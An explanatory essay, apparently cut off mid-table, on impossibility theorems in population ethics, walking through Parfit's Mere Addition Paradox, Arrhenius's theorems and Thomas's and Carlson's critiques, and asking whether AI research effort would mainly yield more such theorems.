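# Impossibility theorems in population ethics, and whether AI labour in ethics would mainly yield more of them

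## What is population ethics, and what does an impossibility theorem in it say?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. Most moral argument takes the people as fixed and asks how to treat them, but many real choices also affect who will exist. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), gives the examples of having another child, funding condoms in the developing world, and deciding whether life-saving treatment should go first to the young, who may still have children, or to the old, who will not. Climate policy has such effects on a larger scale, because the options differ in how many people will live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) observes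 that choosing among these options seems to require a way of ranking populations of different sizes, but argues that the practical difficulty is smaller than it looks.

### Ranking populations

A population axiology is a ranking of possible populations as better, worse or equally good. A population here is a finite set of lives, which may include everyone who ever lives, only the next generation, or only the people affected by some decision. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved many of the theorems in this field, builds the ranking from one relation, "at least as good as". In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he requires this relation to be transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, which in turn is at least as good as Z, then X must also be at least as good as Z. He does not require it to be complete, so a ranking may leave some pairs of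 populations uncompared.

The ranking is based on welfare. A person's welfare level measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A life at zero is neither worth living nor worth not living, a life at a positive level is worth living, and a life at a negative level is one that it would have been better for that person not to have. Theories differ over what makes a life good for someone (pleasure, satisfied desires, some list of good things), but the arguments below mostly do not depend on which theory is right. They do need welfare to have some structure, and Greaves notes the usual assumption that the sizes of welfare differences can be compared, so that a gain from 50 to 80 is larger than a loss from 100 to 80.

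Justice, desert and shared culture may matter as well as welfare, but the comparisons hold them equal. Arrhenius therefore concludes, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, that the problems arise for every moral theory on which welfare counts for something when everything else is the same.

### The total and average views

Suppose a population has n people with welfare levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The two simplest ways to rank populations each calculate one number, V, from these levels and order populations from highest V to lowest.

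Total view: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Average view: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The two views rank all outcomes the same way when n is fixed, since dividing every total by the same n cannot change the order, but they can disagree when n varies. So a person can settle every question about how to distribute welfare among a fixed set of people by maximising the sum, and still have no answer to how many people there should be.

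Both views face problems. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, noticed the problem with the total view in the 1870s, but it owes its fame and its name to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 1986) restates it as the claim that, compared with the existence of, say, ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, the existence of some much larger number of people would be better, other things being equal, even though their lives would be "barely worth living". Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total of one trillion. Any population of more than a trillion people at level 1 has a higher total, so the total view ranks it as better. Parfit asked his readers to imagine lives in that vast population, which he called Z, as painless and drab,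 with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes".

Parfit agreed that nobody will ever face a choice between these two populations, but he did not think this defended a view that ranks them wrongly. Consider the view that only the relief of suffering matters, which implies that the painless destruction of all life would be the best outcome. If that outcome would be very bad, the view is mistaken, even though we lack the means to bring it about.

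The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population at level 1 has an average of 1 however large it grows. Its own implications are arguably worse. If there are ten people at level 100, adding one person at level −10, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at level 50, whose lives are well worth living, lowers it to 75. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the miserable person, an implication known as the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years each; in the other, ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. On the average view, the second hell is better, because each life in it is very slightly less bad.

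### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox gives reason to doubt that a subtler formula would solve the problems with these two. It relies on comparisons between four populations, which most people find easy to make, and uses no formula. Parfit drew the populations as blocks without figures, so the numbers here are illustrative, but they fit his description.

| Population | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
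|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at level 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 100 and 10 others at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| Divided B | two separate groups of 10, everyone at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |
| B | one group of 20, everyone at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

Populations A and A+ differ only in that A+ contains ten extra people, whose lives are well worth living but less good than those of the original ten. Parfit sets the example in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A+, one group lives in the Old World and a worse-off group lives in the Americas, which are empty in A. The two groups do not know of each other, and the inequality between them is not the result of anyone's injustice. If A+ is worse than A, then it would have been better if the people in the Americas had never existed, even though their lives are good and their existence harms no one. Parfit's argument needs only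 the claim that A+ is not worse than A, which is weaker than the claim that the extra people make things better.

Some people say they have no view on whether others should have existed. Parfit replied by describing a population made up of A plus a group of people in torment who passionately wish they had never been born. Everyone agrees that this population is worse than A. So we can compare a population with the same population plus some extra people, at least when the extra lives are terrible, and it would be odd if we couldn't when the extra lives are good.

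Now suppose that the environment changes and A+ turns into Divided B. The ten better-off people drop from 100 to 80, and the ten worse-off people rise from 50 to 80. The same number of people exist before and after, so we can compare the two outcomes using ordinary moral principles, which all imply that Divided B is better. The total gain (300) exceeds the total loss (200), the gains go to the people who had less, and the inequality disappears. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement has to say that a loss to the best-off outweighs a larger gain to an equal number of people who are worse off. Parfit called that the Elitist view, and few people hold it.

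Finally, someone crosses the Atlantic, and the two groups of Divided B become the single population B. This changes nobody's welfare, so B is as good as Divided B and therefore better than A+.

B has twice as many people as A, all worse off than the people in A, and most people who compare the two directly believe that B is worse. If they are right, A is better than B. Since B is better than A+, A must also be better than A+. But we began by agreeing that A+ is not worse than A. The three beliefs (that A+ is not worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that B is worse than A) cannot all be true, so, as Parfit put it, "at least one belief must go".

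No ranking is consistent with all three beliefs, and the table shows which one each of the simple views gives up. The total view ranks the populations B, A+, A, from best to worst, and so rejects the belief that B is worse than A. The average view ranks them A, B, A+, and so rejects the belief that A+ is not worse than A. Someone with a third ranking might instead deny that B is better than A+, but would then have to accept Elitism.

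Readers often suspect a trick, and Parfit considered this suspicion at some length. They object that the extra people were supposed to harm no one, yet in B the original ten have lost a fifth of their welfare. Parfit answered by no longer describing one population as growing out of another. He supposed that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century, and asked only whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed. He then asked, separately, whether a change from A+ to B would have been for the better. Neither question involves adding people, and the answers still conflict with the verdict on A and B.

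A more serious way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to say that the inequality in A+ is bad enough to make it worse than A. Parfit built a stronger argument in reply. He compared A+ with a far more populous outcome, Alpha, in which everyone who exists in A+ is better off, at level 105, and a great many additional groups live at level 45. The inequality in Alpha is arguably no worse than in A+, since nearly everybody in Alpha is equally well off and the better-off group is less than one per cent of the population. So Alpha seems better than A+. He then made a series of changes to Alpha, in each of which the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group gains much more. By repeating both kinds of step, Parfit arrived at an immense population of lives barely worth living, which is the Repugnant Conclusion again. Every step in this chain is an improvement, which makes it harder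 to break than a chain in which some steps are merely "not worse", because, as Parfit (2016) points out in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, X can be not worse than Y, and Y not worse than Z, while X is worse than Z.

### From the paradox to a theorem

The paradox concerns four particular populations, whereas a theorem uses general conditions that any acceptable ranking of populations is supposed to meet. The belief about A and A+ becomes the Mere Addition Principle, under which adding people with lives worth living, while leaving everyone else's welfare unchanged, never makes a population worse. The belief about A+ and B becomes what Greaves calls Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, under which a population with perfectly equal welfare is better than any population of the same size with a lower total. In place of the belief that B is worse than A, theorists usually impose the much weaker condition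 that the ranking not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. A ranking that places B above A can meet this condition, provided it does not also place Z above A.

An impossibility theorem in population ethics is a proof that no ranking of populations meets every condition on a list, where each condition is plausible on its own. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, for example, has five conditions. The simplest is that if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better. It is hard to imagine anyone objecting to that, and the theorem's interest depends on the other four being nearly as hard to reject.

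An impossibility theorem is more general than the paradox. In 1984 Parfit rejected both the total and the average view and looked for what he called Theory X, a theory of how good outcomes are that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and have acceptable implications everywhere else. One of his candidates put no limit on the value of quality or the badness of uncompensated suffering, but limited the value of quantity within any period. Parfit then considered an enormous future population in which one person in every ten billion has a life not worth living. His candidate implied that the outcome would be very good if these lives were spread over many centuries, but very bad if the same lives were all lived in one century. He could not believe this and gave up the candidate in that form. One can keep trying formulas and finding counterexamples indefinitely, and after each failure the next formula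 might still work. A theorem covers every formula that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has written down yet.

Greaves calls it a common mistake to think that these theorems are a problem only for consequentialists, who judge acts purely by their results. She argues that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to how good outcomes are. Avoiding talk of better and worse outcomes does not help much, because Arrhenius has shown that parallel theorems hold if one replaces "is better than" with "ought to be chosen rather than".

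If five conditions are inconsistent, at least one of them is false, but an impossibility theorem doesn't identify which. Parfit made this point about A, A+ and B. We can't show that A+ is worse than A merely by arguing that it is worse than B, which is worse than A. That argument rejects one belief only because it conflicts with two others, and the same kind of argument could be used against any of the three. To have a reason for thinking A+ worse than A, a person has to find it worse when setting aside the rest of the argument. The false claim could also be a background assumption of the proof, such as the transitivity of "better than" or the structure of the welfare scale, and some philosophers would rather give up one of those than any condition on the list. Greaves sums up the choice of a population axiology as a choice of which intuition "one is least unwilling to give up".

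Philosophers have not agreed on a choice. Some accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2016 Parfit was still trying to avoid it, with a view on which some number of very good lives is better than any number of much less good ones. Thirty years earlier, he had written that a forerunner of this view seemed to him "at times, crazy". A few people think the difficulty is overblown; the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2024) holds that largely correct answers are already in print. New theorems are still appearing. *Population ethics under risk* (2025) extends the existing impossibility results to gambles between populations and adds new ones that use only conditions about probabilities.

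Four decades of work in population ethics have produced many proofs whose validity nobody disputes, but no theory that most specialists accept. AI systems can now do some research, and the amount of this work, called AI labour here, depends mainly on computing power and much less on the small number of people who make a career of the subject. If population ethics received a thousand times the effort it has had since 1984, would we learn which condition is false, or would we mainly get more theorems?

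## How does a proof of impossibility work, step by step?

The shortest proof in population ethics uses two conditions and a few lines of reasoning. Arrhenius found it, but his own versions of his theorems are long and heavy with symbols. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, a note of April 2016, the philosopher Teruji Thomas reduced the proofs to their essential steps. Arrhenius includes a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, or on something like it, among his conditions and shows that they are inconsistent. Thomas omits the ban and shows that the remaining conditions imply what it would have banned. The two forms are logically equivalent, but Thomas's is easier to follow.

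### From two conditions to the Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose we number the welfare levels from 1 to 100. Lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. Neighbouring levels have to be very close together. Thomas suggests a difference like the welfare a person gets from eating one gram of chocolate. A scale that fine would have far more than a hundred levels, but using a hundred keeps the arithmetic short.

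One of the two conditions is Egalitarian Dominance. In Thomas's version, if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one at the higher level is better. The other condition is Quantity. Under Quantity, for any number of people at any level above 1, there is some number of people one level lower whose existence would be at least as good. In other words, enough extra people, however many that takes, can make up for a slight drop in everyone's quality of life.

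Suppose that doubling the population always makes up for the slight drop in welfare at each step, and start with 10 billion people at level 100. Quantity then gives a chain of populations, each at least as good as the one before.

| Quantity steps taken | Welfare level | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 99 | 20 billion |
| 2 | 98 | 40 billion |
| 50 | 50 | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
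| 97 | 3 | about 1.6 × 10³⁹ |
| 98 | 2 | about 3.2 × 10³⁹ |

After 97 steps, about 1.6 × 10³⁹ people live at level 3, and this population is at least as good as the original 10 billion. The Repugnant Conclusion requires the vast population to be better, so Thomas takes one more step down, to about 3.2 × 10³⁹ people at level 2, and then compares them with the same number at level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, the level-3 population is strictly better. So a population of about 3.2 × 10³⁹ people with lives barely worth living is better than one of 10 billion with excellent lives.

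Each step in this chain compares neighbouring populations. Quantity does not directly compare level 100 with level 50, let alone with level 3, so only transitivity connects the ends. Because the last step is a strict "better", transitivity also makes the final population strictly better than the original 10 billion people. If the original population were at least as good as the final one, then the population at level 2, which is at least as good as the original, would also be at least as good as the final one, and Egalitarian Dominance rules that out.

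The doubling is only an illustration, and it adds more people than the total view requires, since about 334 billion people at level 3 would already be better than the original 10 billion. If each drop instead called for a millionfold increase, the final population would have roughly 600 digits instead of 40, and the conclusion would still follow. The proof fails only if there is a drop that no number of extra people is enough to make up for.

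Some theories do have such a point. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, discusses a formula that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng called Theory X′. One version of it gives n people with average welfare a the value (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × a. A hundred people at level 100 get a value of about 63, so a large enough population at level 64 has a higher value. With 10 billion people, 1 − 0.99ⁿ is so close to 1 that extra people add next to nothing. They can then make up only for a drop in welfare smaller than 0.00…01, with 43 million zeros after the decimal point. Theory X′ therefore violates Quantity on any reasonable scale, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It does meet a weaker condition, which Thomas calls the Tradeoff Condition. For any given population, enough extra people can make up for a *sufficiently* small drop, but how small it must be may depend on how many people there are already.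 Thomas suspects that Quantity seems obvious partly because people confuse it with this weaker condition. I find this plausible, since few people who accept "a slight loss of quality for a large gain in numbers" have thought about whether "slight" should mean the same thing for small and very large populations.

The chain also looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is still a heap. Thomas argues that several of Arrhenius's theorems have this form. If "better than" is vague, one of the 98 steps may fail even though no particular step definitely does. He thinks this reply is promising, but admits that the toy theories he used to illustrate it do not look very promising.

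### Why Arrhenius changed the target

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can treat the Quantity argument as a proof of something true. Arrhenius knew that several philosophers, among them J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Torbjörn Tännsjö, had done so, and for his 2011 theorem (the sixth in his numbering) he looked for a conclusion that they too would find hard to accept. He started from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies. On that view, 10 billion people in agony at level −100 plus slightly more than two trillion people at level 1 is better than 10 billion people at level 100. The same holds for any level of agony and any number of people suffering it, provided there are enough people at level 1. As Arrhenius points out, one can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for example by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

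He also makes assumptions about the structure of welfare. His proof uses only the order of lives from worse to better, and some pairs of lives may have no order. But he assumes Discreteness, which means that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. He can then number the levels and replace the loose phrase "slightly better off" with "one level higher". If welfare is in fact continuous, he argues, one can pick a finely spaced set of levels and run the proof on those, since a ranking of all populations must also rank the populations at these levels.

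In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Erik Carlson (2015) objects that "one level higher" is a fair substitute for "slightly better off" only if every gap between adjacent welfare levels is slight. This assumption is Finite Fine-Grainedness, and lexical views deny it. Carlson adds that calling a gap slight already involves comparing the sizes of welfare differences, so the theorem needs a little more than an ordering of welfare levels.

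### The five conditions

Egalitarian Dominance appears again, in a slightly stronger form than Thomas's, since only the better population has to be perfectly equal.

General Non-Extreme Priority limits the weight of a tiny benefit to one badly-off person. For any level z, there are a number n, a very high level and a range of very low positive levels such that, whoever else exists, n lives at or above the high level together with one life at z are at least as good as n lives in the low range together with one life at z + 1. So giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as raising one person by a single level, even if that person is in agony.

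Non-Elitism does the reverse for the best-off. For any level x and any level y more than one level below it, there is a number n such that n + 1 people at x − 1 are at least as good as one person at x and n people at y, as long as everyone else is somewhere between y and x. The best-off person drops one level, and n people rise from y to x − 1. Unlike Quantity, this condition keeps the number of people the same.

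Weak Non-Sadism rules out only an extreme version of the Sadistic Conclusion. It requires that there be some number of lives at some negative welfare level such that adding any number of lives worth living to any population is at least as good as adding those negative lives. The negative level can be as low as one likes.

Weak Quality Addition replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion. It requires that, for any population X, there are a number of excellent lives and a number of lives at some negative level such that adding the excellent lives to X is at least as good as adding the negative lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. The total view violates this condition, even though it is very weak, requiring only one such case for each X.

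The order of "for any" and "there is" matters. In General Non-Extreme Priority, a single number n has to work for every background population, whereas in Weak Quality Addition the numbers can change with the background. Some of Arrhenius's informal versions of General Non-Extreme Priority let n depend on the background, and Thomas notes that the proofs then fail.

### The lemmas

The proof first extends three of the conditions so that they cover more cases. The numbers below are all made up to show how the proof works, since the conditions guarantee only that such numbers exist.

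Suppose that n in Non-Elitism is always ten, and that one person lives at level 5 and 1,330 at level 1. In the first round, the person at 5 drops to 4 while ten people rise from 1 to 4, which leaves eleven people at 4. In the second, each of the eleven drops to 3 while another ten people per drop rise from 1 to 3, which leaves 121 at 3. A third round leaves 1,331 people at level 2, and this outcome is at least as good as the original one. The general result, which Arrhenius calls Condition β, is that any loss to any number of people, however large, is made up for if enough others gain, however slightly. Bringing 11 billion people from level 100 down to 2 in this way takes 98 rounds and about 1.3 × 10¹¹² people who each rise from 1 to 2.

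Few people would accept Condition β if asked directly. Thomas agrees that Non-Elitism sounds compelling, but doubts that all-but-imperceptible benefits, to however many people, could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. Carlson has the same doubt, and describes the gain from level 1 to level 2 as one extra second of mild pleasure. Anyone who finds Condition β absurd therefore has to decide whether one of the small steps is wrong or whether a finite number of them can't cover the distance.

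The next lemma applies General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly. Suppose that giving ten people excellent lives instead of barely good ones always outweighs lifting one person by one level. A person at −97 is a hundred levels below level 3, so a thousand excellent lives outweigh lifting that person to level 3, and a billion outweigh lifting a million such people. Arrhenius calls the result Condition δ: a billion excellent lives plus a million lives in agony are at least as good as a billion lives barely worth living plus a million lives at level 3. The number n, here ten, mustn't depend on the background, because the background at each step includes the people needed for the other steps, and every number would then depend on all the others.

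The third lemma removes the lives in agony from Weak Quality Addition, to give a condition that compares only excellent lives with lives barely worth living. Arrhenius calls this condition Restricted Quality Addition: for any population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any sufficiently large number of lives barely worth living. Suppose we add 10 billion excellent lives. By Weak Quality Addition, replacing 9 billion of them with a million lives at −97 and any number of lives at level 3 does not make things better. By Condition δ, replacing the remaining billion excellent lives and the million lives in agony with 1.001 billion lives at level 3 does not make things better either, and all the added lives are now at level 3.

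### Closing the circle

The last lemma combines these results. It uses five populations, in which the number Q is at least 1.3 × 10¹¹². Each population in the table is at least as good as the one below it, and the bottom one is at least as good as the top one.

| Population | Who lives in it | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| Agony | 11 billion at level 100, 1 million at −97 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
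| Mixed | 10 billion at 100, 1.001 billion at 3 | Weak Quality Addition, with General Non-Extreme Priority |
| Drab | 11 billion + Q at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| Drabber | 11 billion + Q at 2 | Non-Elitism |
| Crowded | 11 billion at 100, Q at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism (compared with Agony) |

Going from Agony to Mixed, a billion people fall from excellent lives to barely good ones, and the million people in agony rise to level 3. By Condition δ, this is no improvement. Mixed and Drab both contain 1.001 billion people at level 3, to which Mixed adds 10 billion excellent lives and Drab adds a vast crowd at level 3. Restricted Quality Addition settles this comparison. Everyone in Drab is better off than everyone in Drabber, and the two are the same size, so Drab is strictly better. Going from Crowded to Drabber, 11 billion people fall to level 2 and Q people rise to it, so Condition β applies.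 Crowded and Agony both contain 11 billion excellent lives, to which Crowded adds Q lives barely worth living and Agony adds a million lives of agony. Weak Non-Sadism favours Crowded.

By transitivity, Agony is at least as good as Drab, Drab is better than Drabber, and Drabber is at least as good as Agony. So Agony is better than itself. That is impossible, so no ranking can meet all five conditions.

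The total and average views break the circle in different places. On the total view, Drab is better than Mixed, because three times Q is far more than a trillion. On the average view, the populations get steadily worse from Agony (an average of about 99.98) to Crowded (an average of almost exactly 1). The last comparison fails, because the average view ranks adding a million people in agony above adding Q people with lives worth living. Theory X′ behaves like the average view when populations are this large, so it fails at the same place.

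Some philosophers have suggested giving up transitivity, which would block the argument. Others, such as John Broome, hold that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Arrhenius thinks giving it up helps little, because his parallel theorems about what one ought to choose don't rely on transitivity and still lead to a situation in which every available option is wrong.

### The mistake and its repair

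Thomas found a mistake in this proof and traces it to the third lemma, which removes the agony. Disputes about whether a proof is valid are rare in this field. Carlson criticised the theorem on other grounds in 2015 but accepted the proof as valid given its assumptions.

Weak Quality Addition supplied the figures of 9 billion excellent lives and a million lives at −97 for some background population X. But when the proof makes that exchange, the population also includes another billion excellent lives, reserved for the next exchange. The background is now X plus a billion people, and the condition allows different figures for a different background. It might now take two million lives in agony. Condition δ would then require two billion excellent lives in reserve, which changes the background again, and nothing guarantees that the process ever stops.

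We can prove the lemma if we fix the amount of agony first. We assume that one amount, say a million lives at −97, works for every background, and that only the number of excellent lives may vary. The reserve is then a billion for every background, and we can ask how many excellent lives it takes for the background of X plus that billion. The new condition is slightly stronger than the one Arrhenius stated, but Thomas thinks the strengthening "unlikely to cause further controversy". He seems to be right. To accept Arrhenius's condition but reject the stronger one, someone would have to hold that for each background some amount of agony is bad enough, but that no single amount is bad enough for all of them, and it is hard to see why anyone would believe that.

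Thomas's own version of the corrected result has no quality condition. The other four conditions are enough to show that Drab is better than Mixed, because Drab is better than Drabber, which is at least as good as Crowded, which is at least as good as Agony, which is at least as good as Mixed. The mistake doesn't affect this part of the proof. Thomas then brings the agony back in. Suppose that a crowd at level 3 is a better addition to some population than 11 billion excellent lives. If a billion of the crowd are raised to level 100 and a million others are lowered to −97, the result is at least as good by Condition δ. A billion excellent lives on each side can then be counted as part of the background, so adding a million people in agony and a crowd with lives barely worth living is better than adding 10 billion people with excellent lives. The background depends on the amount of agony,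 because more agony takes more excellent lives to outweigh. Thomas doesn't find this conclusion much less repugnant than the one Arrhenius wanted to prove, though he concedes that the difference between them is not easy to understand.

Thomas needs a weaker dominance condition than Arrhenius did. If Q is larger than Non-Elitism requires, Arrhenius leaves the spare people in Drabber at level 1, so he needs a form of Egalitarian Dominance that covers unequal populations. Thomas puts the spare people at level 2 from the beginning. He therefore has to use Weak Non-Sadism twice, once for the lives at 1 and once for the lives at 2, and so start with twice as many people in agony. But everyone in Drabber is then at the same level, so he needs dominance only between two perfectly equal populations of the same size.

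## How did later theorems close the gaps in earlier ones?

An impossibility theorem is a problem only for people who accept all its conditions, and critics of the early results could usually find one they didn't accept. In most of the later theorems, Arrhenius tries to prove the same kind of result from conditions those critics would find harder to reject.

### Doing without the Mere Addition Principle

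In 1989, five years after Parfit published his paradox, Ng gave an informal proof that no ranking can satisfy both the Mere Addition Principle and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people live at level 100, and we add 10 trillion people at level 1. By the Mere Addition Principle, this doesn't make things worse. The average is now about 1.1, so by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism it would be better if all 10.01 trillion people lived at level 1.2. If the ranking compares every pair of populations, this population is better than the first, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published a formal version in 1991.

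People who wanted to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion now had to give up one of the two principles, and theorists tried giving up each. The philosopher Theodore Sider proposed a formula that keeps Mere Addition. It ranks everyone with a life worth living from best-off to worst-off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and gives each later person's welfare a fixed fraction (say nine-tenths) of the previous person's weight. Two people at level 100 are then worth 100 + 90 = 190. One person at 110 and another at 89 are worth 110 + 80.1 = 190.1, so the formula ranks the unequal pair higher, even though their total welfare is lower. Sider did not advocate the formula, because of results like this.

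Most critics gave up Mere Addition instead. Ng recommended this to anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, and even Parfit, in comments to Arrhenius, rejected the principle for cases where the extra people have lives only just worth living. Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) shows that giving up Mere Addition is not enough. One version of Ng's Theory X′, which violates the principle, gives a single person at level 100 a value of 100. Adding two people at level 1 lowers the value to about 92, but adding one person at level −1 lowers it only to about 94. The theory therefore ranks adding one life not worth living above adding two lives worth living, which is the Sadistic Conclusion.

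The theorem in that paper replaces Mere Addition with weaker requirements. One is the Addition Principle: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, then it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still. Arrhenius knew of no theory in the literature that violated it. Another is Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, which requires that, for some number of excellent lives, adding them along with one life slightly below zero is at least as good as adding the same number of lives barely worth living. These requirements are inconsistent when combined with a dominance condition and bans on the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a mild form of anti-egalitarianism. Holding that A+ is worse than A therefore does not avoid a contradiction.

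### Doing without completeness and measurement

A critic could still reject two assumptions of the 2000 theorem. First, its egalitarian condition refers to average welfare, so the sizes of gains and losses must be comparable. The philosopher James Griffin had suggested denying that they always are. Second, the theorem assumes that the ranking of populations is complete. Parfit's paradox relies on this assumption too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes, the step from "A+ is not worse than A" and "B is better than A+" to "B is better than A" works only if all the populations are comparable.

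*An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) does without both. It came out a year before the other paper but seems to be the later work, since its aim is to correct these two weaknesses in a theorem Arrhenius had written up in 1998. Its egalitarian condition, Minimal Inequality Aversion, uses only the order of lives. For any number of best-off people, there is some larger number of worst-off people such that putting everyone at one level in between is at least as good. The theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority and the ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. It replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with Quality Addition, which requires some population of excellent lives whose addition is always at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living.

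For each of the five conditions, Arrhenius names a theory that breaks that condition and, he says, no other:

| Condition | Theory that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|
| Quality Addition | The total view |
| Minimal Inequality Aversion | Maximax, which looks only at the best-off person |
| Ban on the Sadistic Conclusion | The critical-level view |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
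| Egalitarian Dominance | Complete indifference, which ranks all populations as equal |

The critical-level view, which Blackorby and Donaldson developed with Walter Bossert, counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level. If that level is 10, adding ten people at welfare 5 contributes 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, and adding one person at welfare −10 contributes −10 − 10 = −20, so adding the one bad life is better on this view.

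The table shows that all five conditions are needed for the impossibility, because if we drop any one, some theory meets the other four. The later theorems still leave us to choose which condition to drop, but they change how much we give up by dropping each one.

### A harder conclusion to accept

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion could still dismiss these theorems. Arrhenius answered them in *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003) with a theorem that requires avoiding only the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which the better population may also contain any number of lives in agony. The theorem's other four conditions are Egalitarian Dominance, General Non-Extreme Priority, Non-Elitism and Dominance Addition. Dominance Addition says that a population does not become worse if everyone in it becomes better off and new people with lives worth living join them. Arrhenius later described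 this condition as controversial and as a version of the Mere Addition Principle. His challenge to defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore relied on a relative of the principle he had removed in his earlier theorems.

*One more axiological impossibility theorem* (Arrhenius 2009) and its expanded 2011 version, which contains the five-condition proof described above, solved both problems at once. Weak Non-Sadism replaced Dominance Addition, but Arrhenius had to strengthen the ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion slightly, to Weak Quality Addition. The original ban compares two populations on their own, whereas Weak Quality Addition compares the results of adding each of them to any population.

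The next table lists the whole series in the order of the argument, so the theorem published in 2000 comes before the one published in 1999.

| Result | What was doubtful in the result before | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit, 1984 | (first result) | Three beliefs about A, A+ and B |
| Ng, 1989 | The belief that B is worse than A | A ban on the Repugnant Conclusion only |
| Arrhenius, 2000 | The Mere Addition Principle | The Addition Principle, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority and a ban on the Sadistic Conclusion |
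| Arrhenius, 1999 | Completeness and a scale for welfare differences | Conditions that use only the order of lives |
| Arrhenius, 2003 | The ban on the Repugnant Conclusion | A ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| Arrhenius, 2009, revised 2011 | Dominance Addition | Weak Non-Sadism |
| Thornley, 2021 | Finite Fine-Grainedness | Conditions about small risks |

Some of the conditions became weaker over the series, but not all. Weak Non-Sadism, for instance, follows from the full ban on the Sadistic Conclusion. But when Arrhenius moved from Inequality Aversion, the later form of the egalitarian condition of 1999, to Non-Elitism, he adopted a logically stronger condition, since Non-Elitism implies Inequality Aversion, as Thomas sets out. Arrhenius preferred Non-Elitism because people find it easier to believe. Inequality Aversion is Condition β for populations with no bystanders, and Arrhenius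 grants that it is debatable on its own. He defends it by deriving it from Non-Elitism, but that derivation contained a gap.

### How lexical views escape

The gap was the assumption of Finite Fine-Grainedness, that a finite number of slight decreases leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Carlson had almost finished his 2015 draft criticising it when John Broome sent him an unpublished paper in which Thomas had independently made much the same criticism.

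Cases like one from the philosopher Roger Crisp give reason to doubt the assumption. You are a soul waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or the life of an oyster, which contains only mild pleasure but can last as long as you like. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. Parfit similarly thought that a century of ecstasy would be better than an endless life of muzak and potatoes.

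Such views are called lexical because they order lives as a dictionary orders words. Suppose two numbers describe each life. The first measures higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and the second measures lower goods, such as mild pleasure. We compare lives by the first number and use the second only to break ties. A life at (1, 0) is better than a life at (0, 1,000,000). Two lives differ slightly only if their first numbers are the same.

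On this scale every level has a next one up. Above (1, 1) comes (1, 2), then (1, 3), and each step is slight. But these steps never reach (2, 1), because infinitely many levels lie in between. Arrhenius handled continuous welfare by running the proof on a finely spaced set of levels. Carlson shows that this fails here, because any set with only finitely many levels between any two must contain a jump from a first number of 1 to a first number of 2, and that jump is not slight.

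To rank populations, we add up the first numbers and the second numbers separately and compare the totals in the same way. We can try this on the five populations from Arrhenius's proof, letting an excellent life be (10, 0), a life in agony (−10, 0), and the three lowest positive levels (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). The ranking from best to worst is as follows.

| Population | Total of higher goods | Total of lower goods |
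|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 110 billion | Q |
| Agony | 109.99 billion | 0 |
| Mixed | 100 billion | about 3 billion |
| Drab | 0 | 33 billion + 3Q |
| Drabber | 0 | 22 billion + 2Q |

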